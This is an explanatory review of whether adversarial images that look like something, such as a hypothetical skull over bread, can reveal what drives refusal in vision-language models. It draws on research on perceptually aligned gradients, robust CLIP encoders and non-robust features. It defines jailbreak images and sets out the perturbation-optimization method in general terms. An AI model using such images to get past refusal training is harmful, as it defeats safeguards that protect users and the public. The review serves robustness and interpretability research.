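# What recognizable adversarial images show about refusal in vision-language models

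## What is a recognizable adversarial image, and why might it tell us about refusal?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all VLMs, so a user can upload a photograph and ask about it. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered with an optimization program to make a model misbehave. If the image makes the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, researchers call it a jailbreak image.

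Some adversarial images look like a photograph covered in coloured noise. In others, a person can make out shapes, or even words, that nobody deliberately put there. The program that generates these images scores them only by how the model responds, so whatever appears in the picture might be a clue to what the response depends on. For example, if a pattern that makes a model refuse looks like a skull, the model may have learned to refuse at signs of poison. If this kind of inference worked, it would be an easy way to find out what safety training has taught a model.

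### From an image to an answer

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) before doing anything else. To make it accept a picture, engineers have to turn the picture into vectors of the same kind. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, described a simple way to do this in a model called LLaVA, which researchers still use as a standard test case. A vision encoder, the network that handles the image, cuts it into a grid of small patches and computes a vector for each. The encoder in LLaVA comes from CLIP, a model that learned by matching images with captions. A single matrix W then converts the encoder's output Z into vectors H of the same length as the word vectors:

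H = W · Z

The language model receives these "visual tokens" in one sequence with the tokens of the user's request. It writes its answer one token at a time, conditioning each on everything before it. Liu and colleagues first trained only W, on 595,000 images with captions, and then trained W and the language model together on conversations and questions about images. They never changed the vision encoder, which learned its representations from captions, without any training in refusal.

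Newer models vary this design. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes encoders that work on patches 16 pixels wide, with the maximum number of visual tokens per image ranging from 70 to 1,120. The 12-billion-parameter version has no vision encoder. Instead, a single matrix multiplication turns patches of 48 by 48 pixels into input for the language model. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 was trained on text and images together from the start but still has an encoder, according to *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026). Google has not disclosed how Gemini works.

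All these designs are vulnerable through their image input, because images are much easier to manipulate than text. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) attributes this to the fact that text is discrete, so altering a prompt means swapping whole tokens, while an image has a great many pixel values that are nearly continuous.

### Safety training and what refusal looks like

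After its first round of training, a language model continues text but does not consistently refuse requests. Developers then train it to refuse some of them. Google DeepMind's policies for Gemma 4, for example, cover dangerous instructions, hate speech, harassment and sexual content, and the company filters training data and adjusts training to enforce them.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes an older training method that taught OpenAI's models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the intent that the request seemed to express. When the models refused, they gave the familiar reply, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides such replies into a stock statement of refusal and a rationale that explains it, and either can occur without the other.

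For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to a product, r = h · s, where h scores how helpful a reply is and s scores how safe it is, both between 0 and 1. The reward is therefore zero for an unsafe reply, even a helpful one, and low for a curt refusal, even a safe one. Models trained this way learn to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives, so counting apologies will give the wrong refusal rate.

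A refusal also does not show why the model refused. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three VLMs harmless questions that could not be answered from the accompanying image. They sorted the replies into attempted answers, refusals for lack of evidence, refusals on safety grounds and refusals with no clear reason. They then added an instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones normally. Every question was benign, so a model that followed the instruction had no new reason to refuse. Yet total refusals rose by 10 to 13 percentage points in the smallest model, depending on where the instruction was placed, and changed by about −2 to +6 points in the other two. A rise in refusals alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has detected harm.

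### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, found by optimization, that makes a model behave wrongly. Malik and colleagues write it for a VLM like this:

δ* = arg max L(θ; x + δ, p, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, p the text of the request, y the correct answer and θ the model's parameters. The loss L is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The program searches for the change δ that maximizes the loss, while the constraint keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value. In a targeted version, the researcher picks an output in advance and minimizes the loss for that output instead.

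The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Image files usually store each colour value as a level from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets every value change by up to four levels, or 1.6% of the range. A budget of 16/255 allows a little over 6%.

How visible such changes are depends on who is looking and what they are looking for. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked whether each had been tampered with. People nearly always missed the smallest changes, caught those at 4/255 more often than not, and caught over 80% at 8/255. But they had seen examples beforehand and knew what to look for. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared originals and altered copies side by side and rated the difference from 1 (no visible difference) to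 3 (visible and annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for budgets up to 8/255 and passed 2.5 at 16/255.

Automatic measures of similarity also drop sharply between 8/255 and 16/255. On a common index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the images in *RAID* (2025), a test set for detectors of AI-generated pictures, scored 0.85 at 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255. As a rule of thumb, a change of 4/255 looks like faint grain that a forewarned viewer will often spot, while a change of 16/255 is plainly visible and large enough to draw something.

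### Three things "legible" can mean

Papers on adversarial images use words like "legible" and "interpretable" for three different properties, and an image can have any one of them without the others.

Sometimes the claim is only that the original picture is still visible, as when a person looks at an altered photograph of a panda and still sees a panda. Small perturbation budgets mostly preserve this, but large ones may not. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows a bobsled photograph in which an attack at 16/255 erased the curb of the track. The attack was on a classifier (a network that picks one label for an image) trained to resist perturbations. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), tiny images altered to fool the best robust classifiers often mislead people too.

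A different claim is that the added pattern is itself recognizable. The bobsled attack also left faint images on the white background. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found a more striking example in VLMs they had trained on perturbed images to make them robust. They optimized pictures to make a model output a chosen sentence, a false alarm about a stock market crash. At 16/255, parts of the sentence seemed to appear in the picture as writing. The argument about refusal depends on the pattern being recognizable in a strict sense, which is that people who have not been told the target agree on what the pattern shows.

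The remaining claim is that the model can read the pattern, meaning it can name the object or transcribe the words. VLMs read ordinary rendered text (words shown as pixels) quite well. But a pattern can steer a model without being readable to anybody. In the same experiments by Wang and colleagues, a LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP encoder produced the chosen sentence in every trial at a budget of 4/255, and raising the budget made little visible difference to its adversarial images.

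### Four steps from a picture to a claim about refusal

To get from "this pattern looks like a skull" to "this model's refusals depend on signs of poison", four things have to be true.

1. People agree on what the pattern shows.
2. The model represents the same content.
3. That content is what changes refusal for this image.
4. Refusal in ordinary use depends on that content, because of safety training.

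In a hypothetical case, a user uploads a photograph of a loaf of bread and asks how to get a better crust, and the model answers. A researcher then optimizes a perturbation to the photograph so that the model refuses the same question. In the resulting image, a skull seems to float over the bread, and the researcher concludes that safety training has taught the model to refuse when it detects poison.

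The conclusion can fail if only the researcher sees a skull. Strangers who get the image with no hint might say owl, mask, power socket or mould. Agreement is easy to overestimate, as a dispute among psychologists showed. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, took abstract patterns that a classifier had confidently labelled as objects and asked people to choose among 48 labels. Close to 90% of participants matched the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and found that the average participant had matched it on only about 10% of the images, where guessing would give 2%. They also ran a version with four labels, all of which suited the obvious features of the pattern. For an orange curve, the options were lighter, missile, table lamp and volcano.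 Agreement dropped to 28.5%, with chance at 25%. People had mostly been ruling out bad options by colour and shape. A test of the skull should therefore let viewers answer freely, or at least include other labels that fit the image, such as owl.

Even if strangers all say an image shows a skull, the model may not represent it as one. People might see a skull in two dark blobs above a row of stripes, while the vision encoder might respond to the stripes as fabric. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) measured how much human and model readings can differ, even for classifiers trained to resist perturbations. They generated 1,008 images to which two robust classifiers confidently assigned different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's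 choice about 86% of the time, while the classifiers predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

That last average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers gave opposite answers on every image and so exactly one of them matched each person. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So even when people agree on what an image shows, a given model may classify it differently.

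Now suppose the model does represent a skull, meaning that its internal activations resemble those that real photographs of skulls produce. The skull still might not cause the refusal. A fine texture around it might instead push the activations along the model's refusal direction (a direction whose removal makes refusals rarer). In that case, smoothing the texture away would bring back the baking advice even though the skull remained. Researchers have long known that a model may not use the information they can extract from it, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review by Yonatan Belinkov, describes this as a main limitation of probing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) demonstrates the problem in networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, the count was easy to extract from the vectors for the objects, but replacing those vectors no longer affected the answer.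 In the middle layers, replacing the vectors flipped the answer even though little of the count could be extracted from them. To show that the skull matters, a researcher has to remove it, or add it alone, and check whether the model refuses.

Even if the model discusses the bread when the skull is removed and refuses when it is restored, that result covers only one unusual image. Optimization may have made the skull content stronger than in any photograph, so that the model would still give baking advice for a photo of a loaf beside a plastic skull. The dependence could also be general but unrelated to safety. Google DeepMind included refusals in Gemma 4's training data to reduce made-up answers, and a model trained that way might decline because a skull on a loaf makes it unclear what the picture shows. The reply might even give that reason. To attribute the effect to safety training, a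 researcher would need to find it in ordinary photographs of skulls, and find it weaker or absent in the same model before that training.

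## Why do some optimized images come to look like something?

To optimize an image, a program computes the gradient of the model's output with respect to the pixels. The gradient gives, for each colour value, how much the output would change if that value rose slightly. The program moves every value a small step in the direction that brings the output closer to the desired one, and repeats. The pattern that appears in the picture is therefore the accumulation of many gradients, and it will look like grain if they do.

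A model has perceptually aligned gradients if changing an image along those gradients adds features that people recognize as the target class. Ordinary image classifiers lack this property but some others have it, and the difference comes mostly from training.

### Grain from one classifier, animals from another

The effect first turned up in work on adversarial training, a method for making classifiers resist perturbations. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst altered version of each image:

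min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here Δ is the set of perturbations within the budget. In practice, training alternates between searching for the perturbation that raises the loss most (the inner maximum) and updating the parameters to lower the loss on that perturbed image (the outer minimum). This is slow because every update needs a new search. The only information about human vision in the formula is the budget, which is small enough that people would ignore the changes.

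In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradients of classifiers trained normally and adversarially. The standard classifiers' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained ones followed the edges of the object in the photograph. The researchers then altered test photographs to make the loss as high as possible within a very large budget, meaning a limit on the Euclidean length (ℓ2 norm) of the change, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. For a set of animal photographs, the budget was 1 in training and 40 when making the pictures. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is less than one brightness level per colour value in training and about 26 levels in the pictures. The search produced a grainy copy of the original with the standard classifier, but often produced what looked like an animal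 of a different class with the robust one.

A year later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the effect to generate pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They picked a class, drew a blurry random starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of that class, and adjusted the image to raise the classifier's score for that class. Recognizable objects appeared even without an image prior, a constraint that favours natural-looking structure. The classifier was only 45% accurate on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

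They also scored the pictures automatically, with mixed results. Their method reached 259.0 on the Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently. BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, scored 233.1. On a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better, their method did much worse than BigGAN, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues plausibly attributed the gap to their pictures being in effect adversarial examples, which tend to get confident labels from other classifiers too. The Inception Score therefore probably overstates how good their pictures are.

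Even a robust classifier may rely on something other than the object. When the same researchers trained classifiers only to tell horses from zebras, one type of classifier relied on backgrounds instead of the animals, so raising the score for the other class did not produce a meaningful translation between them. Models also face something close to a two-way choice when they refuse or answer a request. A legible image optimized against a robust model might therefore show the usual surroundings of harmful requests instead of the harm itself.

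### The effect without adversarial training

It was possible that aligned gradients were a quirk of the min-max formula. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested this in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* They used randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier f robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the input:

f_σ(x) = E[ f(x + u) ], with u drawn from N(0, σ²I)

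Smoothing, unlike adversarial training, guarantees that no perturbation within a computable distance will change the prediction. Kaur and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet pictures with added noise, smoothed it with σ = 0.5, and estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies. With a budget of 40, as before, features of the target class appeared, but the pictures often lacked overall coherence. One "solar dish", for example, was several overlapping dishes. The features were scattered over the image at σ = 0.25 but tended to form a single object at σ = 1.00.

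For *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2023), Ganz, Kawar and Elad ran the experiment in reverse. They trained classifiers to have aligned gradients, without showing them any perturbed images, and then measured robustness. Their loss adds a second term to the usual one:

L(θ; x, y) + λ Σ_t [ 1 − cos(∇ₓ f_t(x), g_t(x)) ]

The sum runs over all classes t, f_t is the model's score for class t, and g_t is the direction in which the gradient of that score should point. g_t is difficult to choose. In the crudest version, the researchers picked one arbitrary training image per class and used the direction from x towards it. In the most principled version, they got the direction from a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. They took its estimate of how to make x look more like a real image of class t and subtracted its estimate of how to make x look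 more like a real image of any kind.

The table gives the accuracy of one type of network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 attack, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
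| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Aligning the gradients made the model much more robust but reduced its ordinary accuracy more than adversarial training did. Raising λ made the gradients look more meaningful and the model more robust, which suggests the two properties are closely tied.

The result in the second row of the table is surprising. A line from a photo of a truck to an arbitrary photo of a frog has little to do with human perception, yet training on such lines gave most of the ℓ2 robustness that the diffusion model gave. Both these lines and the diffusion model's directions lead towards real images.

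### Directions in which real images do not vary

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and almost every way of setting them gives static. Real photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and researchers call that part the data manifold. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated that photographs of one kind of thing vary along only about 20 dimensions. Changing a photograph in any other direction moves it off the manifold and gives an image that no camera would produce.

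In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proposed that robust models have off-manifold robustness, meaning that their output changes less when an image is altered in ways that real images do not vary than in ways that they do. The gradient of such a model contains little static, so following it changes an image in ways that real images differ from one another.

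A linear model with two inputs is enough to see how this could come about. Suppose that an image has only two pixels, x1 and x2. In every training image x1 is 1 or −1, equally often, x2 is 0, and the correct output y equals x1. The model is f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2, and training minimizes the average squared error. Since x2 is always 0, the error is

E[(f(x) − y)²] = (w1 − 1)²

Training brings w1 to 1. The loss does not depend on w2, so w2 keeps its initial value, say 3. The gradient of the output with respect to the image is (w1, w2) = (1, 3), so a program that follows it will mostly change the second pixel, which is the same in every real image. The untrained w2 also makes the model fragile. For the image (1, 0), the model gives the correct output, 1. Lowering the second pixel by 0.5 changes the output to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which has the wrong sign.

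Now add random noise with variance σ² to both pixels during training. The noise averages to zero and is independent of the image, so the cross terms vanish and the loss becomes

(w1 − 1)² + σ²(w1² + w2²)

The penalty applies to both weights, but w1 also reduces the error, so training balances the two effects at w1 = 1/(1 + σ²). A nonzero w2 only adds to the loss, so training drives it to 0. With σ = 0.5, the gradient is (0.8, 0), which now points only along real variation, and following it turns an image of one class into an image of the other.

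Adversarial training has the same effect on w2. If the perturbation can have any Euclidean length up to ε, the worst-case loss is (|w1 − 1| + ε√(w1² + w2²))², which is smallest when w2 is 0.

Srinivas and colleagues proved more generally that two fractions become equal as the random noise added to the input gets smaller. The first is the share of the model's response to the noise that remains when only the off-manifold part is added. The second is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. In the example, both are 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9 after ordinary training and 0 after training with noise. So a model ignores small unreal changes exactly when its gradients point along real ones.

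The argument so far is mathematical, but whether robust training gives deep networks this property is an empirical question, and Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) provides some theory for small networks. It shows that standard training on data confined to a linear subspace leaves large gradients perpendicular to that subspace. Starting from smaller weights or penalizing large ones reduces these gradients, as it would in the two-pixel model.

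For larger networks the evidence is experimental. Srinivas and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods at many strengths, and used an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) to estimate the directions in which real images vary. With little or no robustness training, the classifiers were more sensitive to noise outside those directions (off-manifold) than to noise along them (on-manifold). As the strength increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Past a certain point both fell, and accuracy fell steeply with them. At intermediate strengths, the classifiers' gradients most resembled those of a diffusion model, so more robustness does not always mean more legible gradients. Srinivas and colleagues scored this resemblance with a similarity network rather than human viewers, so it is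 only a proxy for legibility.

They also proposed that aligned gradients highlight only the parts of an image that are relevant to the answer. To test this, they added a letter "A" as a distractor to pictures of handwritten digits. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and a robust network was much less so. This is encouraging for using gradients to infer a model's reasons, but digits are an easy case. When there are many diverse classes, the background can also carry information about the label, so there may be no distractor to ignore.

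The two-pixel model is also simplified in that its second pixel carries no information. In real photographs, some grainy patterns do predict the label, and researchers call these non-robust features.

### How much robustness is enough

In the two-pixel model, any noise, however small, eventually removes w2. This suggests that weak robustness training might be enough to make gradients legible, and Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) found something similar in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially with a budget of only 1/255, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 90.95%, against 90.88% for a standard network. Under attack at 8/255, its accuracy was only 4.53%, against 47.37% for a network trained at that budget. Its gradients still followed the objects in the photographs. When the researchers attacked their adversarially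 trained models with a budget of 32/255, a cat turned into a dog and a truck into a car.

Salvatore and colleagues found in 2026 that even fairly robust networks can produce unrecognizable images. For each of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, they started from random noise and changed the image until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. A network with 43% accuracy under attack at 8/255, far more robust than the one trained at 1/255, produced unrecognizable noise for all ten classes. A network with 60% accuracy produced recognizable dogs and horses, and one with 71% produced dogs, horses and deer, but the images for most classes still looked like noise.

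The starting point probably explains much of the disagreement. A photograph of a cat already shows a furry animal with a head and four legs, so a modest change to the face will make it look like a dog, while random noise has none of these features to build on. Salvatore and colleagues also stopped as soon as the network was confident, whereas the earlier researchers continued up to a large budget. A perturbed photograph of a loaf likewise starts with a rounded brown shape, so if a viewer sees a skull in it, part of the resemblance may come from the bread.

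### From classifiers to CLIP

The work above studies classifiers, but VLMs more often get their images through an encoder like CLIP. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, were the first to look for aligned gradients in such an encoder. They fine-tuned CLIP with adversarial training and found aligned gradients in the resulting robust model but not in the original. They could also use the robust model to generate pictures from a written prompt without an image generator. Their method relied on optimizing many altered copies of the picture together, which *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) takes as a sign that the gradients alone are not informative enough to produce realistic images.

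An optimized image can become recognizable under conditions that would not make it realistic. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) optimized each image alone, without altered copies. They fine-tuned CLIP encoders so that perturbations of up to 4/255 would barely change the encoder's output. Then they took the output for a photograph and, starting from noisy grey, searched for an image that would give the same output. With the robust encoder, the search recovered the photograph's subject, colours and layout, and sometimes small details such as text, while the ordinary encoder produced noise. The encoders differed in the same way when the target was a written prompt, and the robust one produced recognizable paintings and public figures. When many altered copies were optimized together, even ordinary CLIP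 could produce meaningful images, so the optimization method also affects legibility.

In ordinary CLIP, an image can score as a close match for a phrase without looking anything like what the phrase describes. Photographs typically score about 0.3 for similarity with a simple caption such as "an image of a cat". Salvatore and colleagues optimized images to score at least 0.6 with phrases like "a photo of a bedroom", and every one looked like static. Optimizing for a string of random letters also produced static.

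Most of this evidence comes from researchers looking at their own pictures. In 2020, the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, still treated it as unconfirmed that robust models are closer to human intuition. Croce and colleagues made a more objective comparison, using a dataset in which people had judged which of two images was more like a third. One ordinary CLIP encoder agreed with people 87.2% of the time, and its robust versions agreed 90.6% or 92.3%, depending on the fine-tuning method. That is a real gain, though judging similarity is easier than naming an unlabelled pattern. The link between robustness and legible gradients also appears in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), where the more robust target models generally had more recognizable structure in their gradients.

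For a VLM like LLaVA, this means that the legibility of an optimized image depends heavily on a part of the model that has had no training in refusal. The gradient has to pass through the vision encoder to reach the pixels, and by the chain rule it equals

∇ₓL = Jᵀg

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder's output, and J describes how that output changes with each pixel. Refusal training changes the language model, so it changes g but not J, which depends only on the encoder. In LLaVA the encoder is ordinary CLIP, which responds strongly to static, so an image optimized to change refusal will probably look like static even if the refusal depends on something as easy to picture as a skull. With a robust encoder and the same refusal training, the image might contain recognizable shapes.

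## Are adversarial patterns flaws of the model or real regularities in its data?

An image that looks like static to people may still hold information about a model's training data. The pattern in the two-pixel model held none, because the fragile weight had nothing to do with the data. If all adversarial patterns were like that, a pattern that changes refusal would be an accident of one network's weights, and nobody could learn from it what safety training had taught. But a pattern that looks like static can also accompany the right answer in thousands of training images. A model that responds to it has learned something true about its data that people don't see.

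Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that much of adversarial vulnerability comes from real regularities in the data. Most later work on the question responds to their paper.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues consider images x with a label y that is either +1 or −1. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image looks, and scale it to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

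E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is γ-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation in the allowed set Δ:

E[ inf_{δ ∈ Δ(x)} y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

Here "inf" means the lowest value that any allowed perturbation can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, so an attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training lowers the average error without regard to the second condition, so the classifier will use any feature that helps.

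A made-up example shows how a classifier can be both very accurate and very fragile. Suppose each image has a label y, which is either 1 or −1, and has one hundred weak features and one strong one, all independent given the label. Each weak feature has mean 0.3y and variance 1. The strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise.

A single weak feature has the right sign only 62% of the time. But the sum of all hundred has a mean of 100 × 0.3 = 30 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of √100 = 10. The sum gets the label wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, so it classifies correctly 99.87% of the time, more often than the strong feature does.

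Now an attacker shifts every feature by 0.6 against the label. Before scaling, the average of y · f goes from 0.3 to −0.3 for each weak feature. The mean of their sum goes from 30 to −30, so the sum is right only 0.13% of the time. For the strong feature, the average of y · f falls from 0.9 to 0.3. When that feature matches the label, the shift reduces y · f from 1 to 0.4 but doesn't change the feature's sign, so it is still right 95% of the time. The weak features are therefore useful but non-robust, and the strong one is robustly useful.

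Adding the strong feature does not protect the classifier from the shift. A classifier that optimally weighs the sum of the weak features and the sign of the strong one is right 99.95% of the time on ordinary images, but about 0.6% of the time after the shift. In a typical image, the hundred weak features together provide about six times as much evidence as the strong one, so they outweigh it.

The shift is also hard to notice. Each weak feature already varies between images with a standard deviation of 1, so a change of 0.6 in any one of them does not stand out. A picture of all hundred changes could easily look like grain, even though together they reverse real evidence about the label.

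### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data and looked at what a new classifier could learn from it. They first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained classifier and let g(x) stand for the activations in its second-to-last layer, from which it computes its scores. For each training image x, they started from a different, randomly chosen training image and altered it to get nearly the same activations:

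min over x_r of ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

Ilyas and colleagues gave the resulting image x_r the label of x. The starting image was unrelated to that label, so in principle only the features that the robust classifier uses should still predict the label. They called the set of these images a robust dataset. For comparison, they built a non-robust dataset in the same way from an ordinary classifier, and its images mostly looked like the unrelated starting images. They then trained new classifiers on each dataset with ordinary training and tested them on the original test photographs.

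| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 attack, budget 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset produced a substantially robust classifier, so the fragility of ordinary classifiers cannot come from the training procedure alone.

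In a well-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training photograph, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class. They then changed the photograph's label to that class. To a person, every image in the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, such as a dog labelled as a frog. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

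In one version, they picked the new class at random, and the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In another, they always changed each class to the next one on the list, so every cat was relabeled as a deer and every dog as a frog, and the new classifier was right 43.7% of the time. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

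The second version is the stricter test because a classifier that learned from the visible animals would have learned to call dogs frogs and scored close to zero on real photographs. The classifier must therefore have learned whatever it got right from the perturbations.

The hundred-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose we relabel an image with y = +1 as −1 and shift every feature by 0.6 towards the new label. The weak features now average −0.3, which matches the new label, but the strong feature is usually still positive, at 0.4. A classifier trained on such images can learn that a negative sum means −1, which is also correct for unaltered images.

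Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its behaviour can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A method that forces explanations, including pictures, to look natural will hide some of what the model uses.

### Leaked cues and genuine bugs

The online journal *Distill* published comments on these experiments, with replies from the original researchers. One comment concerned the version with random labels. An attacker who pushes an image towards a new label also slightly changes its robust features, and if the labels are random, that slight change is enough to create a correlation. In the example, the strong feature starts out unrelated to the random label. After a shift of 0.6 towards that label, it averages 0.6 in images labelled +1 and −0.6 in the others. A new classifier could learn from this faint correlation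 between the label and a recognizable feature.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. With random labels, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on real photographs, and a more flexible one might have extracted more. With labels moved to the next class, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) pointed out in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that they had designed the second version to rule out this kind of leakage. Its result of 43.7% is therefore more reliable than the 63.3% from the random-label version.

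The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is also a problem. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh pointed out that adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one produces a combination that counts as useful and non-robust, even though everything predictive in it is robust. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but argued that such combinations could not explain their results. A perturbation would reverse only the useless part, so a classifier trained on the relabelled images would connect the predictive part with the wrong class and then fail on real photographs. Goh's objection therefore weakens the definition, which ought to be tightened, more than it weakens the experiment.

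*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presented the most serious challenge. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that would fool one network while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, still gave the right answer. These perturbations fooled the target network about 99% of the time but almost never worked on a freshly trained one. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with them. A new classifier trained on ordinary perturbations with an ℓ2 budget got 33.2% of real photographs right, compared with 2.8% for one trained on his perturbations. The latter had instead learned to match the visible animals to their wrong labels.

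Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when its data contain no fragile patterns. He generated images that were either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with a little noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of them. A simple classifier can separate the two kinds perfectly even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. But when he trained a network until it had memorized nearly all 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, pixel changes of only 0.01 were enough to change its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

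Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They had claimed that fixing bugs will not make adversarial examples disappear, because some use patterns that really do predict the label. Nakkiran's results are compatible with that claim. They also make the relabelling experiment more informative, since it can distinguish perturbations that teach a new network about real photographs from those that do not.

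### How many are bugs

Nakkiran had to search specially for his bugs, so his work does not show how common they are in ordinary attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated this. They first repeated the relabelling experiments and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones, somewhat lower than the original figures but far above chance. Then, for each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. They called this average f̃ and computed a score for each successful attack:

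JS_Δ = JS( f̃(original), f̃(perturbed) ) / ρ

JS is a distance between two sets of class probabilities, and ρ is the typical distance between real images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means the attack changes the other networks' outputs about as much as replacing the image with a real one of the new class would. A score near 0 means their outputs barely change, so the attack has exploited a peculiarity of one network. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10 and are therefore likely bugs.

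| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs when the perturbation budget was small, but almost none were at a budget of 8/255. Attacks on the adversarially trained network succeeded much less often, but a larger share of the successful ones were bugs at the same budget.

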